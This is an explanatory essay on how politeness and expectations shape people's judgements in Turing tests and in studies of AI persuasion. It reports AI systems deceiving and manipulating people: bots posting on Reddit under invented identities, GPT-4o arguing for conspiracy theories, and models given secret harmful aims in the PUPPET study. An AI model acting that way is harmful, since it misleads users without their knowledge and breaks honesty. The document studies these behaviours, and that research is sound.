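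In an experiment published in 1967, Garfinkel told ten students that a trainee counsellor would answer their questions about a personal problem, but only with yes or no. He had chosen every answer in advance using a table of random numbers. The students mostly heard the answers as advice on what they had just asked. Contradictory answers made some of them suspicious, but the suspicion faded if the next few answers suited them.

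Something similar seems to have happened at Bletchley Park in 2012. Thirty judges took part in 180 five-minute tests with five chatbots and 25 hidden people. Warwick and Shah, in *Intelligent Agents*, reproduce a conversation in which a judge asked a chatbot the riddle "What is black and white and read all over?" It replied that it had no true sense of colour and could see only "RGB values", the numbers computers use to store colours. The judge typed "That's ok", asked whether the chatbot liked jokes, and ended the test certain that it was human.

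"That's ok" is a polite way to excuse a shortcoming, but a judge who was only being polite would have had private doubts, and this one reported none. The judge may have thought the reply was a person's joke about robots. Under Collins's explanation, unlike politeness, the judge has no doubts to hide, because a judge who finds a sensible reading believes it.

People do even more of this work for Lenny, a program that wastes telemarketers' time. Lenny has 16 recorded phrases in the voice of an elderly man. It waits for a second and a half of silence, then plays the next phrase, whatever the caller has said. In one of the first, he apologises for barely being able to hear. Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and colleagues examined 200 of these calls in 2017. The calls lasted ten minutes on average, and the caller mentioned realising that Lenny was a machine in only 5% of them.

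Early in the call, the apology lets callers attribute replies that don't fit to the old man's poor hearing. Later, when Lenny starts to repeat his stories, some callers decide he is senile, which explains the repetition without making them doubt that he is human.

The 5% figure doesn't show that Lenny fooled the other 95%, because callers could realise the truth and hang up without saying so. The length of the calls is better evidence, since a telemarketer who knew that Lenny was a recording would rarely spend ten minutes trying to sell it something, though one caller who asked "Are you a robot?" stayed on for another 20 minutes to experiment. These callers also had no warning that they might be talking to a machine and hoped for a sale, so they had more reason than a Turing test judge to make the conversation work.

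A well-chosen persona can help a text chatbot in the same way. Eugene Goostman, one of the chatbots at Bletchley Park, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English. In 2014, the organisers of another contest announced that it had fooled 33% of the judges. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) argue that such results usually come less from better technology than from a change in what judges expect. Judges may excuse clumsy answers more readily from a boy writing in a foreign language than from an adult.

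### A rule against trickery

The rules of the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, required judges to be cooperative. Each conversation had a single topic, and judges had to talk naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was whimsical conversation, in which almost any non sequitur is acceptable.

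In 1994, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the rule that judges may only chat. Turing's test is demanding because the judge can ask anything, including questions designed to expose a machine. The rule prevents judges from asking their best questions, so a smooth conversation may show only that they followed the instructions.

A contest that forbids judges to use trickery gives some idea of how a program would do with people who meet it online, since they usually aren't trying to expose it. But it can't show that a judge who was free to probe would have failed to tell the program from a person.

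### Nobody objected, so nobody suspected?

Outside a test, nobody asks people whether they think their partner is human, so researchers may know only that people didn't voice any suspicion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments, from 33 accounts. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or personal experience. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault.

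*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft published anonymously, reports that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers took this as confirmation that AI text is hard to tell from human text, and as a hint that networks of AI bots could "seamlessly blend into online communities". They based these conclusions about what users could tell on what users said in public.

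Users who suspected a bot had several reasons not to say so. The forum exists for civil debate, and its rules forbid accusing others of arguing in bad faith. Science Forums, a different site, goes further and tells members that accusing people of being bots is off-topic. A suspicious user could also have reported the account privately, scrolled past, or replied because the argument was interesting whoever wrote it. Other users may never have seen the comments. According to 404 Media, Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holders.

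Complete silence across more than a thousand comments is still good evidence that few users suspected anything, unless people who suspect a bot almost never say so in public. If 100 users suspected one of the accounts and each had a 10% chance of saying so publicly, the chance that nobody would speak up is about 1 in 38,000. If each had only a 2% chance, it is about 13%. Nobody measured how often people voice such suspicions, and on a forum with rules like these it could be very rarely.

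Asking the users after the moderators revealed the experiment, in April 2025, would not have settled the question either, because some might have claimed suspicions they never had.

### What current tests find

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent three-party Turing test. Their 284 participants each completed eight five-minute rounds, some as judges and some as the hidden person. Judges saw the two conversations side by side and chose which partner was human. The result depended heavily on the machine's instructions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play.

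In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) describe the persona as an introverted, nerdy college student who is into internet culture. They reanalysed 557 pairs of the longer conversations from the same experiment, which involved several AI systems. Judges had correctly told the human from the AI in 54.6% of pairs overall, 68.5% when the AI had no persona and 39.9% when it had one.

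Reluctance to call a partner a machine can't have produced these figures, because a three-party test requires every judge to call one partner human and the other a machine. A judge who doesn't want to insult a person can't avoid the risk by calling both partners human. Politeness may still have led judges to ask gentler questions.

A two-party test leaves room for politeness, because the judge can call everybody human. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one by Jannai and colleagues in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against bots, so they must have done better than 68% with people, which means they leaned towards "human". Tact could explain that, but so could good bots or an expectation that most partners would be people.

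In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish. They used a game format that sociologists, including Collins, had developed to see whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. They expected the AI to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Each of 36 participants acted as a judge, questioning another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 together, while also answering somebody else's questions. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. After every pair of answers, judges chose the human, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 ("Uncertain") to 4 ("Completely certain"). They then gave a final verdict.

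The researchers summarised the verdicts in an identification ratio, which is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, including undecided ones. The ratio is 1 if everybody is right and 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equal in number.

| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each question | 66 | 70 | 42 | −0.02 |
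| At the end | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0.03 |

Judges always had to choose an answer, and the researchers counted a choice as undecided if its confidence rating was 1 ("Uncertain"). This makes the category hard to interpret, since a judge with a definite hunch may have picked that rating to avoid looking foolish if wrong.

The AI passed by the researchers' standard because the judges' final verdicts did not differ reliably from chance. But with 36 games, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. If nobody is undecided, a ratio of 0.36 means 68% of judges are right, so the test can't rule out that judges had a moderate ability to spot the AI.

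When the judges relied on style, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong much more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. Many wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. The judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life (0.14) or for known weaknesses of AI systems (0.29). They were looking for evidence, though often the wrong sort, rather than overlooking it out of kindness.

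Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons a judge may fail to tell human text from machine text. Either the texts don't differ, which they call a failure of encoding, or the judge doesn't use the differences that exist, which they call a failure of readout. They showed 3,824 people short stories about things like irony and deception, each with two answers to a question about the story, one by a person and one by an AI. Some people had to pick the human answer and others the AI's.

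When the AI's answers came from GPT-4, people's sensitivity (d') was 1.36 when they looked for the AI and 1.10 when they looked for the human. With GPT-5 it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 also told the answers apart much better than people did, with a d' of about 2 on both questions.

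So the failure was mostly one of readout, and politeness can't explain it, because these readers had no partner to be polite to. The study also can't show how ready people are to accuse someone of being an AI, because its criterion measures only whether they favoured the first or the second answer. It suggests that wording matters, since people did better when asked "Which is the AI?" than "Which is the human?", even though the two questions have the same solution.

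Hager and colleagues found much the same in conversations. Given transcripts of the 557 pairs, the AI detector GPTZero picked the human in 89.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the people who had the conversations. The software may have had an advantage because it came out after the AI systems it was judging and may have been trained on their output.

### Judges with no partner to offend

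If tact keeps judges from saying "AI", people who only read the conversation should say it more readily. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports an experiment that can test this. In it, 111 students played 616 rounds of a two-party Turing test, 395 of them with an AI partner, and each round lasted up to five minutes. Fifty displaced judges from the same student population each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The researchers alternated between the two halves of the experiment so that timing would not affect the comparison.

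The interactive judges correctly identified 71% of humans and 60% of AIs, and the displaced judges correctly identified 73% and 53%. If "AI" is the accusing verdict, calling an AI an AI is a hit, and calling a person an AI is a false alarm. The formulas for d' and c then give the following results.

| Judges | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
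| Interactive | 60% | 29% | 0.253 | −0.553 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Displaced | 53% | 27% | 0.075 | −0.613 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Both groups leaned slightly towards "human". If tact had caused this, the displaced judges should have had the lower c, but theirs was 0.12 higher. That gap is small and may be chance, but either way the displaced judges were no readier to say "AI". Even if every verdict were independent, the gap's margin of error would be about 0.12, and the real margin is wider because each person gave many verdicts.

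The value of c is also hard to interpret here because it depends on how convincing the machines are, and the pooled figures average over very different ones. Most of the AI partners were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, and some were ELIZA, a 1960s program that largely turns people's own words back on them. Displaced judges recognised ELIZA as an AI 88% of the time, but recognised a version of GPT-4o that wrote informally and made spelling mistakes only 16% of the time. With the same false alarm rate of 27%, c would be −0.28 for ELIZA and 0.80 for the informal GPT-4o, although the same judges assessed both.

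False alarms avoid this problem because they involve only human partners. Judges who had chatted with a person called that person an AI 29% of the time, and readers did so 27% of the time. A tactful judge should most want to avoid this mistake, yet the judges who had chatted made it at least as often as the readers did.

The lean towards "human" may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the judges assumed half the partners were AIs. AIs made up 64% of the partners, but the interactive judges answered "AI" in only about 49% of games, as one would expect from that assumption whether or not they were polite.

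None of this rules out politeness during the chat itself. Displaced judges saw only the questions someone else had chosen to ask. If the interactive judges had kept to small talk out of tact, both groups would have had the same thin evidence, and comparing their verdicts would not show that politeness had limited the questions. To detect this, a researcher would have to examine the exchanges themselves, as in the Conversational Action Test. The interactive judges also gave their verdicts after the chat had ended, when they had less reason to be tactful.

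ELIZA's results also limit Collins's argument. If judges mended all faulty replies, ELIZA should have passed easily, because its replies leave so much for the other person to fill in. Judges who know they are in a test seem either to mend less than Lenny's callers did or to notice that they had to mend.

### A machine's words from a human mouth

Corti and Gillespie separated a machine's words from its appearance by using what they call an echoborg, a person who relays a chatbot's words. The woman with the earpiece in their repair experiment was an echoborg. In three earlier studies, researchers examined how people perceived such a partner.

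In the first, judges typed questions to a person and to the chatbot Cleverbot for ten minutes and then had to say which was which. Some read the answers on a screen, while others heard two women speak them and knew that the women were only relaying words. All 21 judges in the text group identified the person, as did 18 of the 20 who heard the words spoken. The voice and body raised the chatbot's average rating for humanlikeness from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10 but hardly changed the real person's rating. A judge can therefore rate a machine as more humanlike without being any more likely to think it is a person.

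In the second study, the researchers told people that their partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read the words on a screen, 11 thought somebody was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite the speaker.

The third study came closest to everyday life, because the researchers said nothing about chatbots and told people they were meeting another participant. Most of those who read the replies on a screen felt they had talked to a computer, while few of those who met the speaker in person did. But 15 of the 20 who met her suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about shyness or about talking to people with a disability. The in-person group rated her humanlikeness at 2.7 out of 10 on average, no higher than the text group's 3.0, and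 also felt less comfortable.

This illustrates Collins's point, because people who could see a human being found human explanations for the strange replies. It also shows why researchers shouldn't take an answer of "human" to mean that the participant suspected nothing. Someone who says afterwards that they talked to a person may have found the conversation very odd and blamed it on the experiment.

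Most people in the text group volunteered their suspicion when the researcher interviewed them about their partner, before any mention of computers. That makes it harder to argue that people generally hide such suspicions out of politeness. However, the interviewer had asked for their impressions, while nobody asked r/ChangeMyView users for theirs.

### People taken for machines

Judges are willing to call real people machines, which also counts against a strong form of the politeness account. In the first Loebner contest, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a volunteer who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one thought no human could know so much about the subject.

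At Bletchley Park, none of Kevin Warwick's six judges recognised him as human. In one conversation, he joked about *The Good Life*, a 1970s British television comedy. The judge had apparently never heard of it and decided that he was definitely a machine. Another judge reached the same verdict after a hidden person said "I do not have a name". Both judges were friendly throughout, but this did not affect their verdicts, so a courteous transcript is poor evidence that the judge believed the partner was human.

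Rathi and colleagues describe a judge who was completely certain that a student was an AI, partly because the student mentioned bringing chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends. Another judge was just as certain that GPT-4o was a person because it wrote "hbu" and "prob". Judges in that experiment sometimes cited excessive politeness as a reason for answering "AI", so a person who is careful to be polite in a Turing test may be mistaken for one.

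Expectations can also lead people to mistake ordinary human speech for a machine's. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an AI system that books appointments by telephone. Soon afterwards, a recording of a person making a restaurant booking appeared online, and some listeners were sure that the caller was the AI. One pointed to a pause of a second and a half at the start, and another to how abruptly the caller came to the point.

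## Agreeing with a persuasive AI without being convinced

In a persuasion study, researchers can't check a judge's answer against a known fact, as they can when the judge has to tell a person from a machine. If a judge rates a claim at 45 out of 100, talks to a chatbot and then rates it at 60, the only evidence of a change of mind is the new rating. The arguments may have convinced the judge, or the judge may have raised the rating because rejecting them all felt awkward or because the study seemed to be about changing people's minds.

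### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish compliance, which is agreeing outwardly, from acceptance, which is also agreeing privately. People who go along without being convinced comply without accepting. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had students sit in a group and say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the group were secretly working for Asch, and on some rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student agreed with them on about a third of those rounds, although people working alone hardly ever made a mistake. Some of these students later told Asch that they had assumed the group was right, and others that they had known it was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. When Asch let people write their answers privately, they followed the group much less often.

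Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in 1955. Under normative influence, people try to meet others' expectations. Under informational influence, they treat what others say as evidence. Only normative influence leads people to agree without being convinced. A judge who raises a rating because the chatbot seems to know more than they do has accepted the claim, even if the reason is poor.

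In 1958, Herbert Kelman separated compliance from acceptance by varying who would see people's answers and when they gave them. Students at a historically Black college heard a recorded speaker argue that some colleges should stay all-Black even if the courts ended segregation. They signed one questionnaire, which they expected the speaker to see, answered a second anonymously straight afterwards, and completed a third a few weeks later in a different setting. Students who heard a speaker with power over their college's funding agreed mainly on the signed questionnaire, while those who heard an expert still agreed weeks later.

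Studies of AI persuasion usually include something like Kelman's second questionnaire, and some add the third. They rarely include the first, in which the persuader sees the answers, so they can't show how much agreement disappears when the answers are private.

In 2018, Nicole Salomons and colleagues tried to separate trust from conformity in people's responses to robots. Earlier researchers had repeated Asch's line test with groups of robots and found little conformity. Salomons's team instead used a game with no objectively correct answers, which 30 people played with three small robots. People who saw the robots' choices before finalising their own switched to match them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for people who didn't see them. Many stopped switching after the robots made a plainly wrong choice.

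If people had agreed with the robots to fit in, they should have done so in both the line test and the game, and one mistake by the robots would have given them little reason to stop. Trust explains the results better, because people don't need help to compare lines but may want it when the answer is unclear. However, the experiment was small, and a player's final choice in a game doesn't show what they privately preferred.

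### Rating, talking and rating again

Most AI persuasion studies compare people's ratings before and after they talk to a model instructed to persuade them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand established the pattern in 2024 with a study of 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, then GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the same AI about something unrelated. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average.

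A control group rules out some alternative explanations for a change in ratings, but not politeness toward the persuader. Suppose that judges start at 45 on average, and that those who talk to the persuasive AI finish at 57 while those in the control group finish at 48. The researchers subtract the control group's 3-point rise from the other group's 12-point rise and report an effect of 9 points. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 judges who talked to the persuader were unconvinced but added 10 points each because a flat rejection felt rude. Their politeness accounts for 3 of the 9 points. Comparison with the control group doesn't remove it, because nobody in that group heard an argument they could politely agree with.

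Some researchers have the AI argue for a claim with half the judges and against it with the other half. The table shows what each comparison removes.

| What could move the second rating | Compared with no conversation | Compared with a neutral conversation | Compared with an AI arguing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift between the two ratings | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Mood or tiredness from chatting to an AI | Left in | Removed | Removed |
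| Going along with the AI's argument | Left in | Left in | Left in, from both groups |
| Giving the researcher the expected change | Left in | Mostly left in | Left in, from both groups |
| Being convinced | Left in | Left in | Left in, from both groups |

Comparing groups that heard opposite arguments rules out a general tendency to give higher ratings the second time as the cause of the difference between them. But judges who agree out of politeness raise their ratings in one group and lower them in the other, which also widens that difference.

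### How far ratings and votes moved

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so 42,357 different people took part. People rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Afterwards, they were 9.4 points closer to the model's position, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation.

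In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' minds during three national elections in 2024 and 2025. Before talking to a model, people wrote about the issue or quality that mattered most to them. The model then argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how many more people per 100 said they would vote for a candidate when the model argued for that candidate than when it argued for the rival. For Canada and Poland, it gives the results under the standard instructions, which let the model use facts.

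| Country | People in the experiment | Candidate the AI argued for | Extra votes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | 2,306 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

A fourth experiment asked roughly 500 people about a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. According to Scientific American, it produced the largest shift of all. People probably had weaker opinions on psychedelics than on Donald Trump, which would make them easier to convince but also more willing to concede a point out of politeness.

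The American voters in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale. In the study's peer review file, one referee described shifts of two or three points, and another pointed out that moving from 100 to 98 concedes very little. A polite voter could easily concede that much without being convinced. The votes are better evidence because a person can't shift a vote slightly towards a candidate, though undecided people could still have named the AI's candidate to be agreeable.

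In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the effects in the United States were strongest among people who had opposed the AI's candidate. Real persuasion would produce this pattern because opponents have the most room to shift toward the candidate. Polite agreement without a change of mind would also produce it, because supporters have no disagreement to hide.

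The AI in the 2024 conspiracy study argued only against such theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue both for and against them. The 2,724 Americans in the three experiments each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers included only people who had rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The table gives the average change in that rating.

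| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

One person was at first 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the AI described secret documents and laboratory findings, the person wrote that everyone needed to "stand up and help with change", and then rated their certainty at 99%. Politeness seems unlikely to explain such a strong response. But most people moved much less, and a shift of 10 points could easily be a polite concession.

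These experiments used models weaker than today's, so the figures probably understate what AI can now do, but the problem of interpreting them remains.

### What the judges knew, and who was asking

In all three projects, people gave their ratings in an online survey, not to the chatbot. That should reduce any wish to spare the chatbot's feelings, as long as people believe that the survey and the chatbot are separate. Lin and colleagues' participants had some reason to doubt this, because the model's instructions included their earlier survey answers so that it could tailor its arguments. In one Polish conversation, the model mentioned that the voter had put their chance of voting at 89 out of 100, and praised them for seeing how much the choice mattered. Anybody who read that would know the chatbot had been given one of their answers, and might expect it to be given later ones too.

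It isn't entirely clear whether participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), they did. But according to the published methods for the American experiment, participants were told that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, that the AI was neutral, and that they should be open and honest. They learned afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. Many had probably guessed by then, since the AI spent three rounds praising one candidate.

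Hackenburg and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the consent process and the briefing made the experiment less like a real campaign. In the 2026 conspiracy study, participants knew they would talk to an AI assistant, and those whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory learned afterwards that the research was about persuasion.

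In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) hid the aim more thoroughly in an experiment called PUPPET. Their 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a secret aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, and learned about the secret aims only at the end. Because the conversation looked like ordinary advice, they had less reason to suspect that the researchers wanted their beliefs to change, though they might still have wondered why they were asked twice whether high-risk investments were generally beneficial.

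| Study | What people knew beforehand | Comparison | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | They might talk to an AI model | No persuasive conversation | One month later, for some of those who talked to GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | The study was about how humans and AI interact | AI arguing for the rival | More than a month later |
| Costello and colleagues | They would talk to an AI assistant | AI arguing the opposite | Same session, after a correction |
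| Shen and colleagues | They would get advice from an AI | AI with a different secret aim, or none | Same session |

Hiding a study's aim and asking participants to be honest may reduce demand effects, but neither measures how large those effects are. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss several limitations of their experiments but don't mention demand effects, and Costello and colleagues describe no test for them. At least the online surveys had no interviewer waiting for an answer, unlike the Bangalore phone study.

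Parts of these studies would have made people less willing to show they had changed their minds. Before the conversation, Hackenburg's participants had to explain their opinion in writing, and Lin's had to say why their chosen issue mattered and what they thought of the candidates' positions. Someone who has just defended an opinion may be embarrassed to drop it ten minutes later. If this embarrassment affected people's answers more than politeness did, the measured effect could be too small.

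### A month later

Someone who agreed with an AI only to go along with it has little reason to keep agreeing a month later, so lasting change is better evidence of belief than a rating taken straight after the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month among people who had talked to GPT-4o. About a third of the effect lasted in the American voter experiment, and the 2024 conspiracy study found no fading after two months.

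The part of the effect that faded may have been real persuasion rather than courtesy. People forget arguments, and those who talked to an AI about politics probably heard plenty of opposing ones in the following month. The people in the conspiracy study may have heard fewer. They had also chosen the theory and its evidence themselves, so the AI could answer their actual reasons for believing it.

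The part that lasted wasn't necessarily persuasion either. People may remember roughly what they said and want to be consistent, particularly when the same researchers ask again. Going along with a claim can also lead people to believe it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell somebody that a dull task was enjoyable. Students paid one dollar later rated the task more favourably than those paid twenty, apparently because a dollar was too little to justify the lie. Similarly, a judge who politely tells a chatbot "good point" several times might come to think its points were good.

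Follow-ups also miss people who don't return. In the American experiment, 84% of participants returned. As a check, Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original opinion.

Their estimate of how much lasted is also indirect, because it comes from a regression that uses each person's change right after the conversation to predict their change a month later. Some people's ratings would have moved for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the estimate includes whatever part of that movement lasted. Comparing the pro-Harris AI group with the pro-Trump AI group a month after the conversations would avoid this problem, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups.

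### Other beliefs and behaviour

If an argument really changes how someone sees the world, it should affect their other beliefs too. People agreed more with a set of 15 general statements about conspiracies after Costello and colleagues' AI argued for one conspiracy theory, and less after it argued against one. The 2024 study found a similar effect on belief in unrelated conspiracy theories.

Spread is weaker evidence than persistence, because people answered the general questions right after the chat. Someone who had just conceded that the moon landing might be fake could easily see which answers would be consistent with that. Spread would be more convincing if it appeared weeks later, in a survey that people didn't connect with the chatbot.

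The correction at the end of Costello and colleagues' experiments has the same problem. People whose AI had argued for the theory learned that it might have misled them, and a second AI then rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The rebuttal may have taught them something new. But by then everyone knew which answer the researchers considered correct, and a low rating was also a way to avoid looking gullible. People who had agreed with the first AI without being convinced would have found it especially easy to lower their ratings.

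Actions that take money or effort would be better evidence than any rating, but these studies measure very few of them. One referee pointed out that the voter experiments didn't measure real behaviour such as turnout or donations. PUPPET doesn't measure such behaviour either. Shen and colleagues call their work behaviourally validated, but they mean that they compared computer predictions with people's own ratings of their beliefs. They acknowledge that such ratings can be biased and may not match what people do, and suggest that later studies measure what people are willing to pay or donate. Their review of earlier work lists one data set with real donations, PersuasionForGood, but its persuaders were people.

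In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation and deception on the conversations. Almost none of the scores were reliably related to how far people's ratings moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the final rating from the conversation and the first rating. Their predicted changes had a correlation of about 0.4 with the real ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

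That doesn't necessarily show that the ratings reflected what happened in the conversation. A model could get some of this right without reading the conversation, because people who start near the end of a scale tend to move towards the middle. Also, somebody who agrees in the chat without being convinced will probably do the same in the survey, so a prediction based on the chat can match their rating even when the rating doesn't match their belief.

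### Same questions, different persuaders

Comparisons between AI persuaders can rule out some of these explanations. If people answer the same survey for the same researchers, a general wish to please should add about the same amount to every group's ratings, so it can't explain why one model has a bigger effect than another. Hackenburg and colleagues found such a difference even between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, so something in what the newer model wrote must have made the difference.

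Telling models to use facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more, on average, than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the other person's views and listens to them, did worse than the simple instruction. If people agreed mainly to be nice to a considerate partner, deep canvassing should have done well. But conversations could last at most ten turns, so a model that began by listening had less time to argue.

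Lin and colleagues found that telling models not to use facts cut the pro-Poilievre model's effect on votes in Canada from 9.8 to about 2.9 per 100 people. It made no reliable difference to the pro-Carney model's effect, or to the effect of either model in Poland.

When the AI had to stick to accurate arguments in Costello and colleagues' third experiment, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory. The published figures imply that belief still rose by about 8 points in the rest, compared with 11.9 points with the standard model. Participants' general politeness can't easily explain why requiring accuracy weakened promotion but not debunking. However, people signed up for the two experiments separately, so the groups may have differed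 in other ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI. A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them about 3 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. People reading a message have no conversation partner to please, so politeness to the AI probably explains at most the extra 3 or 4 points. It may explain none of them, since a conversation also lets the AI make more arguments and answer objections. Readers could still have wanted to please the researchers.

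Another way to test for politeness is to tell people that they are talking to a human. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and others in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. Some people thought it was a human expert and others knew it was an AI, but confidence in those beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups. If people had mostly been agreeing out of politeness, it should have fallen more among those who thought they were talking to a human.

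All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that politeness could also increase with the quality of the argument. A better argument is more convincing, but it is also harder to reject without seeming stubborn, and it gives a judge who wants to please the researchers a respectable reason to agree. To explain these results, however, politeness would have to depend closely on the facts, the model and the truth of the claims, but hardly at all on whether the partner was human. It is simpler to suppose that many people found some of the arguments convincing.

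### Feeling influenced without changing position

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (April 2026) criticised persuasion research for relying on a single final measurement, such as a changed opinion or a voting intention. They argue that one conversation can affect, to different extents, how convincing people find an argument, how influenced they feel, what they believe and what they do.

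In one study, 770 Italians talked to one of four AI models once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held to their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity. Most people who began with strong convictions kept them throughout, yet many reported that the conversations had changed their views to some extent.

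Agreeing out of politeness would explain that mismatch. The question "How much did this change your views?" encourages a polite answer, and people can say "quite a bit" without having changed any particular opinion. Carrillo and colleagues prefer to interpret the answer as a sense of having been influenced, which could be sincere. People may find an argument impressive, or learn something from it, without changing sides.

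The study can't show that the AI failed to persuade people, because it had no control group and people first rated their convictions after the first conversation. If that conversation changed someone's mind and the change lasted, their ratings would still look stable. The survey also asked about the strength of people's initial arguments, which they might still consider good after changing their conclusion. In the first three rounds of each conversation, the software offered people ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which gave them unusual encouragement to resist.

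People who trusted AI more reported more change in their views and rated the AI as more humanlike. They may have been more open to its arguments, or they may have rated it generously on everything. Agreeable people also reported more change, perhaps because they were easier to persuade or perhaps only because they were more polite.

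## Collecting answers that politeness cannot easily distort

Researchers can make a polite answer less tempting by rewording the question, limiting who sees the answer or paying judges for correct answers. Each technique weakens only some motives for politeness, so the choice depends on which motive the researcher suspects.

### Asking about the claim, not the chatbot

Asking judges "Which of these statements are true?" rather than "Did it lie to you?" lets them assess the claims without accusing the chatbot. A judge can mark the Einstein myth as false without admitting to having believed it earlier.

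| Question | Does a yes accuse the chatbot? | Does a yes admit to being fooled? | What a candid answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did it lie to you?" | Yes | Possibly | Whether the judge suspects bad intent |
| "Did it say anything untrue?" | Yes, more mildly | No | Whether the judge recalls a falsehood |
| "Did you believe it when it said that?" | Only by implication | Yes | What the judge remembers believing |
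| "Which of these statements are true?" | No | No | What the judge believes now |

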